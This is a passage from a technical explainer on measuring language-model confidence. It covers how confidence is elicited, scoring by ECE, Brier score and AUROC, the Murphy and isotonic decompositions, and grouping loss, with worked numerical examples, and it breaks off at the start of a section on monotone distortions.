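# Telling distorted confidence from real ignorance in language models

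## How a model's confidence is obtained and scored

A language model is a program that continues text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Its confidence in an answer is a number or phrase that expresses how likely the answer is to be right. Users want to know this because a wrong answer usually reads just like a right one, and few of them can check everything. The study of confidence predates language models, and meteorologists were scoring probability forecasts in 1950 with a measure that is still used.

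Language models are often overconfident, meaning that their confidence is higher than their accuracy. An evaluator then has to decide whether to correct the confidence values or ignore them. Suppose two models answer the same ten questions, and each gets six right with an average confidence of 95%. Model A gives 97% for every right answer and 92% for every wrong one, while model B gives 95% for all ten. Model A's confidence is far too high on its wrong answers, but an evaluator could correct it by treating 97% as "right" and 92% as "wrong", provided the pattern holds on new questions. No such conversion can separate model B's right answers from its wrong ones, because they all have the same value. An evaluator can't tell from these numbers alone whether model B has no information about which of its answers are right, or has that information but fails to express it.

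### Getting a confidence value

There are dozens of methods for obtaining a model's confidence. *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026), a benchmark for medical consultation, covers 27 of them. Nearly all are variations on four ideas, which can be illustrated with the question "Who was the third president of the United States?" (Thomas Jefferson). The question comes from *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), an early study from the AI company Anthropic.

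The most direct way to obtain a model's confidence is to ask for it. The prompt requests an answer and a percentage, and the model writes its stated confidence, as in "Thomas Jefferson, 95%", or uses a label such as "very likely" instead of a number. *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (Wang, Ma and Liu, 2025) compares the single number with two other formats. In one, the model lists its best few guesses with a probability for each, and the probabilities can total more than 100%, such as 80% for Jefferson and 30% for James Monroe. In the other, it must spread exactly 100% over all the answers it considers possible, with a "none of the above" entry for the remainder. An evaluator who can see the model's token probabilities can also read off the probability of every percentage from 0% to 100%, not only the one the model writes, as *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*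 (2026) does. Stated confidence can be obtained from text alone, so it works through any chat window, but it is sensitive to how the evaluator phrases the request.

Token-probability confidence skips the asking. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the probability of a whole answer $y$ to a question $x$ is the product over its $T$ tokens:

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

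A model's probability for an answer is the product of its token probabilities, so if "Thomas" gets 0.60 and "Jefferson" after it gets 0.98, the answer gets 0.59. Longer answers multiply more factors below 1 and so score lower, which is why many evaluators use $p(y \mid x)^{1/T}$ instead, where $T$ is the number of tokens. Here that gives 0.77. As Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) point out in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, the answer's probability is the only confidence signal that the model produces by construction, without anyone having to elicit or interpret it. On open questions, however, a low value may only reflect a choice of phrasing, because "Jefferson", "Thomas Jefferson" and "It was Thomas Jefferson" are the same answer and divide the probability among them. Kadavath and colleagues avoided this problem in multiple-choice questions by labeling the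 options with letters, so that each answer was a single token.

For open questions, Kadavath and colleagues used P(True). The model first answers the question. In a second prompt, the evaluator shows it the question and the proposed answer, asks whether that answer is (A) True or (B) False, and reads the probability that it will choose the "True" option. The wording of the answer matters little here, because the model is judging one fixed answer. "True" itself can be written in several ways, so *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) adds up the probabilities of several spellings, with and without a capital or a leading space. In a variant from Kadavath and colleagues, the second prompt also lists five answers the model gave on separate attempts. In their example, about the third president, these are James Monroe, Thomas Jefferson, John Adams, Thomas Jefferson and George Washington,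 and the model is asked whether "James Monroe" is true.

A list like that is already a measure of confidence. Sampling agreement is the share of repeated attempts that give the same answer. With $K$ attempts $a_1, \dots, a_K$ and most frequent answer $\hat{a}$,

$$\text{agreement} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} \mathbf{1}[a_i = \hat{a}]$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Jefferson appears twice in five, so the agreement is 0.4. Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, note that the scale is coarse and changes with $K$: five attempts allow only the values 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. Each attempt also costs a full run of the model. And a model that has absorbed a popular misconception will repeat it every time, with an agreement of 1.

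These values can differ for the same answer. A model might assign "Thomas Jefferson" a probability of 0.59, produce it in 40% of attempts, and write that it is 95% confident. A claim that a model "is calibrated" therefore means little unless the reader knows which value the evaluator measured.

### Scoring it

Every score needs, for each answer, a confidence $c_i$ between 0 and 1 and a label $z_i$ that is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The label is easy to get for trivia or arithmetic but hard to get for an essay. Below, $C$ and $Z$ stand for the confidence and label of an answer drawn at random.

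Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy. Of the answers given at 70%, 70% should be right, and likewise at every other level:

$$\Pr(Z = 1 \mid C = c) = c \quad \text{for every } c \text{ that occurs}$$

A model can meet this definition even if its confidence never varies. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) give the standard example in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*: a model that attaches its overall accuracy to every answer has no calibration error, but its confidence is the same for right and wrong answers. Model B would do this if it wrote 60% each time.

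Discrimination is the degree to which right answers get higher confidence than wrong ones. Write $C^{+}$ for the confidence of a random right answer and $C^{-}$ for that of a random wrong one. Confidence discriminates in the useful direction when

$$\Pr(C^{+} > C^{-}) > \Pr(C^{-} > C^{+})$$

Discrimination depends only on the order of the confidence values, so Model A would still discriminate perfectly with 3% and 2% in place of 97% and 92%.

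The usual measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). The evaluator sorts the $N$ answers into $B$ bins by confidence, takes the gap between average accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the number of answers $n_b$ in its bin:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{B} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(b) - \text{conf}(b)\bigr|$$

With ten bins of equal width, every answer from both models falls in the 90% to 100% bin. Both models therefore have an ECE of $|0.60 - 0.95| = 0.35$, which doesn't distinguish the repairable model from the other one. ECE doesn't capture differences within a bin, and it depends on where the bin edges lie. With twenty bins, model A's 97% and 92% fall in different bins and its ECE rises to 0.39, although its answers are unchanged. Because ECE uses absolute values, it also doesn't show whether a model was too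 sure or not sure enough.

The Brier score, the meteorologists' measure of 1950, does without bins. It is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (c_i - z_i)^2$$

A lower score is better. If an answer has a chance $p$ of being right, the expected penalty for giving confidence $c$ is $p(1-c)^2 + (1-p)c^2$. This is smallest at $c = p$, so a forecaster gains nothing by reporting a number above or below $p$. Model A scores 0.339 and model B scores 0.363. The score depends on both calibration and discrimination, so a reader who sees only 0.339 cannot tell how much of it comes from poor calibration and how much from poor discrimination.

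AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination alone. It is the chance that a random right answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one, with ties counting half:

$$\text{AUROC} = \Pr(C^{+} > C^{-}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(C^{+} = C^{-})$$

Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ordering gives 1. Model A has six right and four wrong answers, which makes 24 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer has the higher confidence in every pair, so the AUROC is 1. Model B has equal confidence in both answers in all 24 pairs, so its AUROC is 0.5. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so a model can have an AUROC of 1 and still be wrong on four of the ten answers it was more than 90% sure of.

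### Stages of training

A confidence figure is also specific to one stage of a model's training. A base model has only been pretrained, so it has learned to predict the next token in a very large body of text. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example of how such a model responds to a question. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", Llama 3.1 405B Base supplies George W. Bush, then goes on to mention the governor of Florida, an executive order and some facts about the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which has had further training, answers in two sentences.

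Post-training is all training after pretraining, and Lambert divides it into three methods. One is instruction tuning, also called supervised fine-tuning, which teaches the model to answer in the expected form by continuing next-token prediction on pairs of requests and good responses.

Preference training uses comparisons between answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rank several answers to the same prompt, a second model learns to predict the rankings, and the language model then learns to produce answers that the second model scores highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without a separate scoring model or reinforcement learning.

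The newest method is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which trains a model on questions whose answers can be checked. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) describes it as replacing the learned scorer with a fixed rule that gives each attempt a reward of 1 or 0, for example by comparing the final line of a solution with the known result. In its plain form, the reward is the correctness label $z$, so a lucky guess gets the same reward as a well-founded answer.

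Post-training often worsens calibration, so it is important to compare the same model across training stages. This requires checkpoints from each stage, but most companies release only the final model. The Allen Institute for AI also releases intermediate checkpoints. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) presents a model family with checkpoints from pretraining, instruction tuning, DPO and RLVR.

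### What depends on the distinction

The simplest use of confidence is to withhold answers below some threshold. Shen (2026), in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, describes the outcome with two numbers. Coverage is the share of questions that the system still answers, and risk is the share of those answers that are wrong:

$$\text{Cov}(\tau) = \frac{|\{i : c_i \ge \tau\}|}{N}, \qquad \text{Risk}(\tau) = \frac{|\{i : c_i \ge \tau,\ z_i = 0\}|}{|\{i : c_i \ge \tau\}|}$$

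For model A, a threshold $\tau$ of 96% gives 60% coverage and no errors. For model B, any threshold either accepts every answer, at a risk of 40%, or accepts none. *GLiDE* (2026) distinguishes such external thresholds, which the operator can change at will, from an "I don't know" that the model itself produces. The model learns that response in training, and adjusting a threshold afterwards does not alter it.

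Often the alternative to answering is to hand the case to a person, and then the right threshold follows from the costs. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, work it out for a person's time costing $c_\ell$ and an error costing $c_w$. Acting on an answer with chance $p$ of being right costs $(1-p)\,c_w$ on average, and handing it over always costs $c_\ell$, so the system should hand over whenever

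$$p < 1 - \frac{c_\ell}{c_w}$$

If an error costs four times as much as a person's time, the threshold is 75%. This assumes that the model's confidence equals $p$, the chance that its answer is right. A model whose confidence is 20 points too high will act on answers whose chance of being right is as low as 55%.

Both models in the example report confidence above 75% on every question, so each acts ten times and makes four errors. If handing a question to a person costs 1 and an error costs 4, the total cost for each model is 16. After an evaluator corrects model A's scale, the model hands over its four wrong answers and the cost drops to 4. Correcting model B turns every 95% into 60%, so it hands over all ten questions at a cost of 10. That is less than 16, but the reduction comes from knowing the model's overall accuracy, which the evaluator could have used without any confidence values.

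The same distinction affects how to read a published calibration figure, when there is one. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense looked through the technical reports of nine recent model families, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 among them, and found no calibration results in any. Where figures do exist, accuracy is the first thing to check. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*, consider a model that gives the same confidence $q$ to everything and is right with frequency $a$:

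$$\text{ECE} = |a - q|, \qquad \text{Brier} = q^2 + a(1 - 2q)$$

If model B learns enough facts to be right 90% of the time but still writes 95% for every answer, its ECE falls from 0.35 to 0.05 and its Brier score from 0.363 to 0.093. Its confidence still doesn't help distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones.

Publications also differ in how they calculate calibration error. Shen uses ten bins of equal width, while Kadavath and colleagues use ten bins with equal numbers of predictions. The leaderboard for Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of 2,500 very hard questions, reports a root-mean-square error, which squares the gaps before averaging and so gives large ones more weight. In late 2026, its second and third entries had almost the same accuracy, 46.50% and 46.44%, but calibration errors of 20 and 51. The third model would get an error of about 51 if it stated 97% confidence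 in every answer, though other patterns could also produce that error. The leaderboard doesn't report AUROC, so readers cannot tell whether that model's confidence is higher on the questions it gets right.

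## Splitting a score into calibration error and information

In the ten-question example, models A and B had similar Brier scores, 0.339 and 0.363. Splitting each score into calibration and discrimination parts shows that a correction could lower model A's score to 0 but model B's only to 0.24.

### The Brier decomposition

Suppose a model uses $K$ different confidence values $c_1, \dots, c_K$. Let $w_k$ be the share of its answers that have confidence $c_k$, $a_k$ the accuracy of those answers, and $\bar a$ the accuracy over all answers. By the formula for the expected Brier penalty, with $a_k$ as the chance of being right, the average penalty at confidence $c_k$ is

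$$a_k(1-c_k)^2 + (1-a_k)c_k^2 = (c_k-a_k)^2 + a_k(1-a_k)$$

Multiplying out either side gives $c_k^2 - 2a_kc_k + a_k$. On the right, the first term is zero when confidence equals accuracy. The second term doesn't contain $c_k$, so changing the confidence value has no effect on it. Averaging over all $K$ values gives

$$\text{Brier} = \sum_k w_k(c_k-a_k)^2 + \sum_k w_k\,a_k(1-a_k)$$

Sanders introduced this two-part form in 1963 and Murphy split the second part further in 1973, according to the short history in Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Early Stopping*. Murphy's step needs only the usual formula for a variance, $\sum_k w_k a_k^2 = \bar a^2 + \sum_k w_k(a_k-\bar a)^2$. Substituting it gives the Murphy decomposition:

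$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\sum_k w_k(c_k-a_k)^2}_{\text{reliability term}} - \underbrace{\sum_k w_k(a_k-\bar a)^2}_{\text{resolution}} + \underbrace{\bar a(1-\bar a)}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

The reliability term is the mean squared gap between confidence and accuracy. The name is misleading because a higher value means less reliable confidence. Resolution is the variance of accuracy across the confidence values. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) describes it as the variance of the confidence values after recalibration. It is subtracted because higher resolution improves the score. Uncertainty depends only on how often the model is right. It is the score of a forecaster who always gives $\bar a$, and it equals 0.24 at 60% accuracy.

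The best possible correction replaces every $c_k$ with $a_k$. This removes the reliability term and leaves uncertainty minus resolution. Berta and colleagues show that calibration error can therefore be read as the amount by which the best correction lowers the score. In the ten-question example, model A's score splits into $0.339 - 0.24 + 0.24$ and model B's into $0.123 - 0 + 0.24$.

### Three models with the same ECE

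That example was unusually tidy because model A's confidence perfectly separated right answers from wrong ones. A larger, less tidy example uses new versions of both models and adds a model C. Each model answers 1,000 questions, gets 600 right, and states 99% confidence on half of the questions and 90% on the other half.

Model A is right on 90% of the answers it gives with 99% confidence, and on 30% of those it gives with 90% confidence. Model B is right on 60% at both confidence levels. Model C is right on 30% at 99% confidence and on 90% at 90% confidence.

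All three have a mean confidence of 94.5%, and all three have an ECE of 0.345. For model A the two gaps are 0.09 and 0.60, for model B 0.39 and 0.30, and for model C 0.69 and 0, and each pair averages 0.345. The terms for model A are

$$\text{reliability term} = \tfrac12(0.99-0.90)^2 + \tfrac12(0.90-0.30)^2 = 0.184$$

$$\text{resolution} = \tfrac12(0.90-0.60)^2 + \tfrac12(0.30-0.60)^2 = 0.09$$

and the uncertainty is $0.6 \times 0.4 = 0.24$, which makes a Brier score of 0.334.

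Model A's answers form 240,000 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer has the higher confidence in 157,500 pairs, and the two are tied in 75,000. Each tie counts as half, so the AUROC is $(157{,}500 + 37{,}500) / 240{,}000 = 0.8125$.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at 99% confidence | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Accuracy at 90% confidence | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
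| ECE | 0.345 | 0.345 | 0.345 |
| AUROC | 0.8125 | 0.5 | 0.1875 |
| Brier score | 0.334 | 0.361 | 0.388 |
| Reliability term | 0.184 | 0.121 | 0.238 |
| Resolution | 0.09 | 0 | 0.09 |
| Uncertainty | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Brier score after the best order-keeping correction | 0.15 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Brier score after the best unrestricted correction | 0.15 | 0.24 | 0.15 |

Model B has the smallest reliability term, so by that measure it is the best calibrated of the three. But it is also the only one whose confidence is useless to a user, because its accuracy is the same at 99% confidence as at 90%.

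Model C has the worst Brier score, yet its confidence is as informative as model A's. An evaluator who knew the pattern could replace 99% with 30%, leave 90% alone, and reach a Brier score of 0.15. Resolution measures only how much accuracy varies across confidence levels, regardless of whether it rises or falls as confidence increases. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (Prati and Johari, 2026) describes an extreme case in which a forecaster gives 0% to everything that happens and 100% to everything that doesn't. This forecaster has the highest possible resolution and a reliability term of 1.

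These differences disappear if the evaluator puts both confidence values in one bin. With a single bin from 90% to 100%, all three models would have a reliability term of 0.119, a resolution of zero and a total of 0.359, which does not match any model's actual Brier score. Prati and Johari prove that the binned decomposition is exact for a model that replaces each confidence value with its bin's mean, and that this model's score generally differs from the original model's.

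A correction can also destroy resolution. If model A gave 60% every time, its ECE would be zero, but its Brier score would fall only to 0.24 when it could have fallen to 0.15. Chidambaram and Ge (2024), in *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models*, took an image classifier with 85% accuracy and replaced all its confidence values with a single accuracy estimate from held-out images. ECE fell from 0.094 to 0.002, compared with 0.026 under temperature scaling, a standard correction, but the Brier score rose from 0.227 to 0.275. Part of the rise probably came from spreading the remaining probability evenly over the classes the model didn't choose, since their Brier score covers all 1,000 classes. This correction would still have ranked first in a publication that reported only accuracy and ECE.

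### A bound from ECE and the Brier score

Many publications report an ECE and a Brier score but no resolution. The two numbers still limit what the resolution can be. ECE averages absolute gaps and the reliability term averages squared ones, and the average of squares is never smaller than the square of the average:

$$\sum_k w_k(c_k-a_k)^2 \;\ge\; \Bigl(\sum_k w_k|c_k-a_k|\Bigr)^2 = \text{ECE}^2$$

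Binning doesn't break the inequality. Within a bin, gaps in opposite directions cancel, so an ECE that uses each bin's mean confidence can only be lower than the one in the formula. Since the best correction removes the whole reliability term,

$$\text{Brier after the best correction} \;\le\; \text{Brier} - \text{ECE}^2$$

$\text{ECE}^2$ is 0.119 for each of the three models, so by the bound their corrected scores are at most 0.215, 0.242 and 0.269. The true corrected scores are 0.15, 0.24 and 0.15.

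A reader can compare the bound with $\bar a(1-\bar a)$, which is 0.24 here. Model A's bound is 0.025 lower, so its resolution must be at least 0.025 and its confidence must contain some information. The bounds for models B and C are above 0.24, which correctly leaves open whether their confidence contains information, since only one of the two models has any.

This guarantee applies to unrestricted corrections, and also to order-keeping ones if confidence is not too low at any level. In that case ECE equals mean confidence minus accuracy, and subtracting that difference from every confidence value lowers the Brier score by the square of the difference. Otherwise, the guarantee can fail badly for order-keeping corrections. A model that is right half the time, with 0% confidence in its right answers and 100% in its wrong ones, has a Brier score and an ECE of 1. The bound is then 0, but no order-keeping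 correction can bring the Brier score below 0.25.

### Other scoring rules

The Brier score is one of many proper scoring rules. A rule is proper if a forecaster who knows the true chance can't get a lower expected penalty by giving some other number, and strictly proper if every other number makes the expected penalty higher. The log score is also strictly proper, with a penalty of $-\log c$ for a right answer and $-\log(1-c)$ for a wrong one.

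For any such rule, let $s(p,q)$ be the expected penalty for giving $p$ when the true chance is $q$. Define the entropy $e(q) = s(q,q)$, the penalty that remains even with the right number, and the divergence $d(p,q) = s(p,q) - s(q,q)$, the extra penalty for giving $p$. For the Brier score, $e(q) = q(1-q)$ and $d(p,q) = (p-q)^2$. The general decomposition is

$$\text{expected score} = \sum_k w_k\,d(c_k,a_k) - \sum_k w_k\,d(\bar a,a_k) + e(\bar a)$$

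with the same three terms in the same order. DeGroot and Fienberg derived it in 1982 for outcomes with two possibilities, such as right and wrong. Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, extended it to any finite number of outcomes, and mentions learning of the earlier result only late in the work because few atmospheric scientists knew it.

With natural logarithms, models A, B and C have log scores of 1.06, 1.42 and 1.78, and the best unrestricted correction lowers them to 0.47, 0.67 and 0.47. The log score penalizes a wrong answer at 99% confidence much more than the Brier score does, so the models are further apart before correction. After correction, models A and C again have equal scores, and model B again does no better than stating 60% confidence on every answer.

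Bröcker also shows that a better-informed forecaster has at least as much resolution as a less informed one under every strictly proper rule. One forecaster is better informed than another, in this sense, if they could produce a statistical imitation of the other's forecasts by randomly altering their own, without knowing the outcomes. Processing a confidence value therefore cannot increase its resolution. When forecasts are miscalibrated, however, the better-informed forecaster can get a worse total score. For example, model B's confidence is a coin flip between 99% and 90%, which anyone could imitate, yet model B scores better than model C.

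### Corrections that keep the order

To use model C's information, an evaluator has to assign lower confidence to the answers that model C was more confident in. Most evaluators would hesitate to do this, because a reversal may be an accident of the test set. Standard corrections, including temperature scaling, therefore never reverse the order of two answers' confidence.

Isotonic regression finds the best correction of this kind. It chooses the non-decreasing function of confidence with the smallest squared error, and the usual way to compute it is the pool adjacent violators algorithm of 1955. Suppose a model gave 100 answers at each of four confidence values, with these results:

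| Confidence | Right answers out of 100 | Isotonic correction |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60 | 50% |
| 70% | 70 | 50% |
| 80% | 20 | 50% |
| 90% | 80 | 80% |

The algorithm works through the values from lowest to highest.

1. Start with one block for each confidence value, and give each block its accuracy: 0.60, 0.70, 0.20, 0.80.
2. Compare neighboring blocks. 0.60 and 0.70 are in order, but 0.20 comes after 0.70 and violates it.
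3. Pool the two violators into one block with their joint accuracy, $(70+20)/200 = 0.45$.
4. Look back. The new block, at 0.45, is now below the 0.60 before it, so pool again: $(60+70+20)/300 = 0.50$.
5. Go on to the next block. 0.80 is above 0.50, so nothing changes and the algorithm stops.

Each final block is in effect a bin whose edges are set by the data. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020) proposed using these blocks instead of hand-picked bins in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*. For one set of rain forecasts, the plot of observed frequency against forecast probability changed drastically depending on whether it used 9, 10 or 11 equal bins. The isotonic fit doesn't require anyone to choose the bins, and among corrections that preserve the order of the forecasts, it scores best under every proper scoring rule, including the Brier score.

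The decomposition compares three scores: $S$ for the original confidence values, $S_{\text{iso}}$ for the values after isotonic correction, and $S_{\text{const}}$ for giving $\bar a$ as the confidence every time.

$$S = \underbrace{(S - S_{\text{iso}})}_{\text{miscalibration}} - \underbrace{(S_{\text{const}} - S_{\text{iso}})}_{\text{discrimination}} + \underbrace{S_{\text{const}}}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

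Neither of the first two components can be negative. If accuracy never falls as confidence rises, they equal Murphy's reliability term and resolution.

The rain forecasts were for Niamey, Niger, in the summer of 2016. One method, which used 52 simulations from the European weather center, had a Brier score of 0.266, worse than the 0.244 of a constant forecast and the 0.234 of a simple reference forecast from climatology. But its discrimination component was higher, at 0.044 against 0.032 for the reference. Isotonic correction would bring the two scores to 0.200 and 0.212, reversing their order. With only 86 forecasts the difference may be due to chance, but it illustrates how the more informative source can have the worse total score.

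For model C, accuracy falls from 0.9 to 0.3 as confidence rises from 90% to 99%. The algorithm pools the two values at 0.6, which gives a corrected score of 0.24, a miscalibration component of 0.148 and a discrimination component of zero. Prati and Johari prove that the two isotonic components never exceed the unrestricted terms. Both fall short by the same amount, which is the difference between the two corrected scores:

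$$\text{resolution} - \text{discrimination} = S_{\text{iso}} - S_{\text{unrestricted}}$$

This gap measures the information in the confidence values that conflicts with their order. It is 0 for models A and B and 0.09 for model C. In the four-value example it is $0.2275 - 0.1925 = 0.035$, because the 80% answers were right less often than the others.

Resolution and the discrimination component can both be above zero when the AUROC is 0.5. Suppose a model uses three confidence values equally often, with accuracies of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.9 from lowest to highest confidence. The AUROC is exactly 0.5 because the high accuracy at the lowest confidence offsets the high accuracy at the highest. The resolution is 0.08. The discrimination component is 0.02 under the order-keeping correction, which still separates the highest confidence value from the other two.

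### Random confidence that looks informative

The formulas above treat $a_k$ as the true accuracy at each confidence value. On a real test it is an estimate, and estimates from few answers vary by chance. The decomposition counts this variation as resolution.

The effect is greatest when no two answers have the same confidence, which is common with token probabilities. Each $a_k$ then comes from one answer and is either 0 or 1, so the "best correction" replaces every confidence value with the outcome. Resolution then equals uncertainty for any model, as Prati and Johari note, and even random confidence values would get a perfect corrected score.

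With fewer values the error is smaller but can still mislead. If confidence has no relation to correctness, the average resolution on a test of $N$ answers is

$$\frac{K-1}{N-1}\,\bar a(1-\bar a)$$

For 1,000 answers and two confidence values, this is 0.0002, which is negligible. For 100 answers and 20 values, it is 0.046, half of model A's resolution, even though the confidence carries no information about which answers are correct.

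Isotonic regression reduces the problem because it can't follow every rise and fall, but it doesn't eliminate the problem because some random sequences happen to rise. With 100 answers, 60% accuracy and random confidence values that all differ, the discrimination component averages about 0.010. *Training Negatives Still Matter After Calibrating Answerability Readouts* (2026) uses the isotonic decomposition only to describe where a difference in Brier scores comes from, and bases its conclusions on scores from unseen data.

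The most direct remedy is held-out fitting, in which the evaluator learns the correction on one part of the data and scores it on another. The evaluator can also split the data into several parts and rotate them, so that every answer is used for both fitting and scoring. Random confidence then gains nothing, because the chance pattern in the first part doesn't recur in the second. It usually scores slightly worse than the constant forecast.

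A noisy correction can harm good confidence values. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026), in *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores Reliability, Information Loss and Uncertainty*, fitted order-preserving corrections to models of loan default and tested them on separate cases. The log score of a logistic regression improved from 0.73 to 0.55, while that of a random forest worsened from 0.52 to 0.63. A poor held-out score after correction therefore doesn't prove that the confidence values lacked information, especially if the fitting set was small.

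The evaluator can also measure the error directly by leaving the confidence values in place, randomly shuffling the "right" and "wrong" labels among the answers, and repeating the whole analysis, including any binning or isotonic fit. Shuffling breaks any connection between confidence and correctness, so any remaining resolution is due to chance. A thousand shuffles give a distribution to compare with the real result. With 100 answers and 20 confidence values, an apparent resolution of 0.05 would be unremarkable, since shuffled labels produce 0.046 on average.

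Statisticians have worked out formulas for the same purpose. Siegert (2013), in *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition*, gives standard errors for estimates of the three Brier terms, with and without a bias correction, and finds that the correction makes the estimates more variable. Dimitriadis and Puke (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Score Decompositions*, regard isotonic fits as prone to overfitting and use a straight line instead, which allows them to test whether two forecasters differ in calibration or in discrimination. They found that professional forecasters of US inflation had significantly better discrimination than surveyed consumers but similar calibration. Comparisons of the total scores had usually found no significant difference.

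### Different chances behind the same confidence

The terms so far describe what someone can learn from the confidence value alone, but answers with the same confidence can have different chances of being right. *Beyond Calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) gives the example of a cancer test that is calibrated for a group of patients because it assigns them a 60% risk and 60% of them have cancer. Yet everyone in one half of the group could have cancer, and only 20% of the other half.

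Let $X$ stand for everything an observer knows about a case, including the confidence $C$. Write $q(X)$ for the chance that the answer is right given all of this, and $a(C)$ for the accuracy at confidence $C$. Among answers with the same confidence, $q(X)$ averages to $a(C)$. The variance formula that produced Murphy's decomposition then splits $a(C)(1-a(C))$ into the variance of $q(X)$ and the average of $q(X)(1-q(X))$. With $\mathbb{E}$ for the average over all cases, the Brier score becomes

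$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\bigl[(C-a(C))^2\bigr]}_{\text{reliability term}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\bigl[(a(C)-q(X))^2\bigr]}_{\text{grouping loss}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\bigl[q(X)(1-q(X))\bigr]}_{\text{irreducible loss}}$$

Kull and Flach named the middle term grouping loss, but the idea is older. In *Calibrating sufficiently*, Tasche (2021) credits Murphy and Winkler with observing in 1977 that forecasts can have a reliability term of zero and still be wrong about individual cases. In a simple example from Charpentier and Fernandes Machado, the event has a 90% chance in half of all cases and a 10% chance in the other half, and the forecaster gives 50% every time. The reliability term is 0, the grouping loss is $0.4^2 = 0.16$, and the irreducible loss is 0.09.

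Grouping loss reveals two possibilities for model B. Suppose half of its questions are about geography, where it is right 90% of the time, and half about chemistry, where it is right 30% of the time, and that its confidence is unrelated to the subject. To an observer who sees the subject, the score is

$$0.361 = 0.121 + 0.09 + 0.15$$

Suppose instead that every question has a 60% chance of a correct answer, whatever else the observer knows. The split is then $0.121 + 0 + 0.24$. In the first case, the observer could lower model B's score to 0.15 by using the subject instead of the model's confidence. In the second, no information available to the observer could lower it below 0.24. ECE, AUROC, the Brier score and Murphy's three terms are the same in both cases.

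The split depends on what counts as $X$, and an observer can add information in stages. Let $q_0$ be the chance given the confidence value alone, $q_1$ the chance given some further information, and so on up to $q_m$, where each stage includes everything from the one before. The same argument applies at each stage and gives a chain rule:

$$\text{Brier} = \mathbb{E}\bigl[(C-q_0)^2\bigr] + \sum_{j=0}^{m-1}\mathbb{E}\bigl[(q_j-q_{j+1})^2\bigr] + \mathbb{E}\bigl[q_m(1-q_m)\bigr]$$

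Each term in the sum is how much the score can improve with one more stage of information. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado prove the rule for all proper scoring rules by replacing the squares with divergences. For a language model, the first stage could be its stated confidence, the second could add its internal activations, and the third could add the answer key. The term between the first two stages is then the information about correctness that is in the activations but missing from the stated confidence.

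The final term is irreducible only given the information available at the last stage. Someone with the answer key knows whether each answer is right, so $q_m$ is always 0 or 1 and the term is zero. For model B and its two subjects, the full chain would then be $0.121 + 0.09 + 0.15 + 0$.

Recalibration reduces the reliability term, but reducing the grouping loss requires a different confidence value that retains more of the available information. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado checked this in a simulation where they knew every true probability. Recalibration brought the reliability term close to zero and left the grouping loss almost unchanged. Giving the model a second input reduced the grouping loss considerably, and rounding its output to a few levels increased it.

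Grouping loss is harder to measure than calibration error because nobody knows $q(X)$ outside simulations. Perez-Lebel and colleagues estimate a lower bound by taking cases with about the same confidence, dividing them into regions by their other features, and comparing the regions' accuracies. If answers at 70% confidence fall into two equal regions with accuracies of 60% and 80%, the grouping loss at that level is at least $0.1^2 = 0.01$. It may be higher, because the chance of a correct answer can also vary within a region.

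Two errors can push this estimate too high. Measured accuracy differs between small regions by chance even when the true probabilities of being correct are equal, so the method subtracts the expected size of these differences. Binning also inflates the estimate. If an evaluator puts model A's 99% and 90% answers in one bin, their accuracies of 0.9 and 0.3 look like variation at a single confidence level and add 0.09 to the estimated grouping loss, although model A's confidence does separate them. The method estimates and subtracts this contribution too.

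With both adjustments, Perez-Lebel and colleagues found grouping loss in pretrained image and language networks, particularly on data unlike their training data. A positive result shows that some feature of the cases carries information that the confidence value lacks. A zero result is weaker evidence, because dividing the cases into different regions might have revealed a difference.

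## Which distortions a later correction can undo

Recalibration can remove the reliability term, but it can't restore information lost before the model stated its confidence. Suppose a model has a calibrated estimate $u$ of the chance that each answer is right but writes a different number $c$, and the evaluator sees only $c$. How much the evaluator can recover about $u$ depends on how $c$ differs from it.

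### Five kinds of distortion

A monotone distortion is a change of scale $c = g(u)$ in which $g$ is strictly increasing:

$$u_1 < u_2 \;\Rightarrow\; g(u_1) < g(u_2)$$

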